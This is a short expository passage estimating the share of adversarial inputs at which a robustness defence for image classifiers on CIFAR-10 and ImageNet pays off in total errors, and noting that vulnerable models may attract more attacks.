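A defence reduces the total number of mistakes only if attacks make up more than a certain share of inputs. Goodfellow put this break-even share at 7.1% for one ImageNet defence in 2018, counting all mistakes as equally bad. We can update the estimate with the July 2026 figures if we assume that an undefended model gets everything wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, the leading defended model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended one on ordinary images and 75.3 points more accurate under attack, so the break-even share is 7.3%. On ImageNet, the leading defended model loses 12.2 points and gains 62.1, so the share is 16.4%.

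Few services could expect one input in six to be an attack. But if a mistake under attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the shares fall to 0.8% and 1.9%. They rise again if attackers ignore the L∞ budget, because the defence then gains less than was assumed in these figures.

The calculation also treats the share of attacks as fixed. Goodfellow points out that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks. Someone who finds a useful weakness will exploit it again and tell others, whereas fog doesn't become more common when a car handles it badly. A low rate of attacks in the past is therefore a less reliable guide to the future than a low rate of fog.
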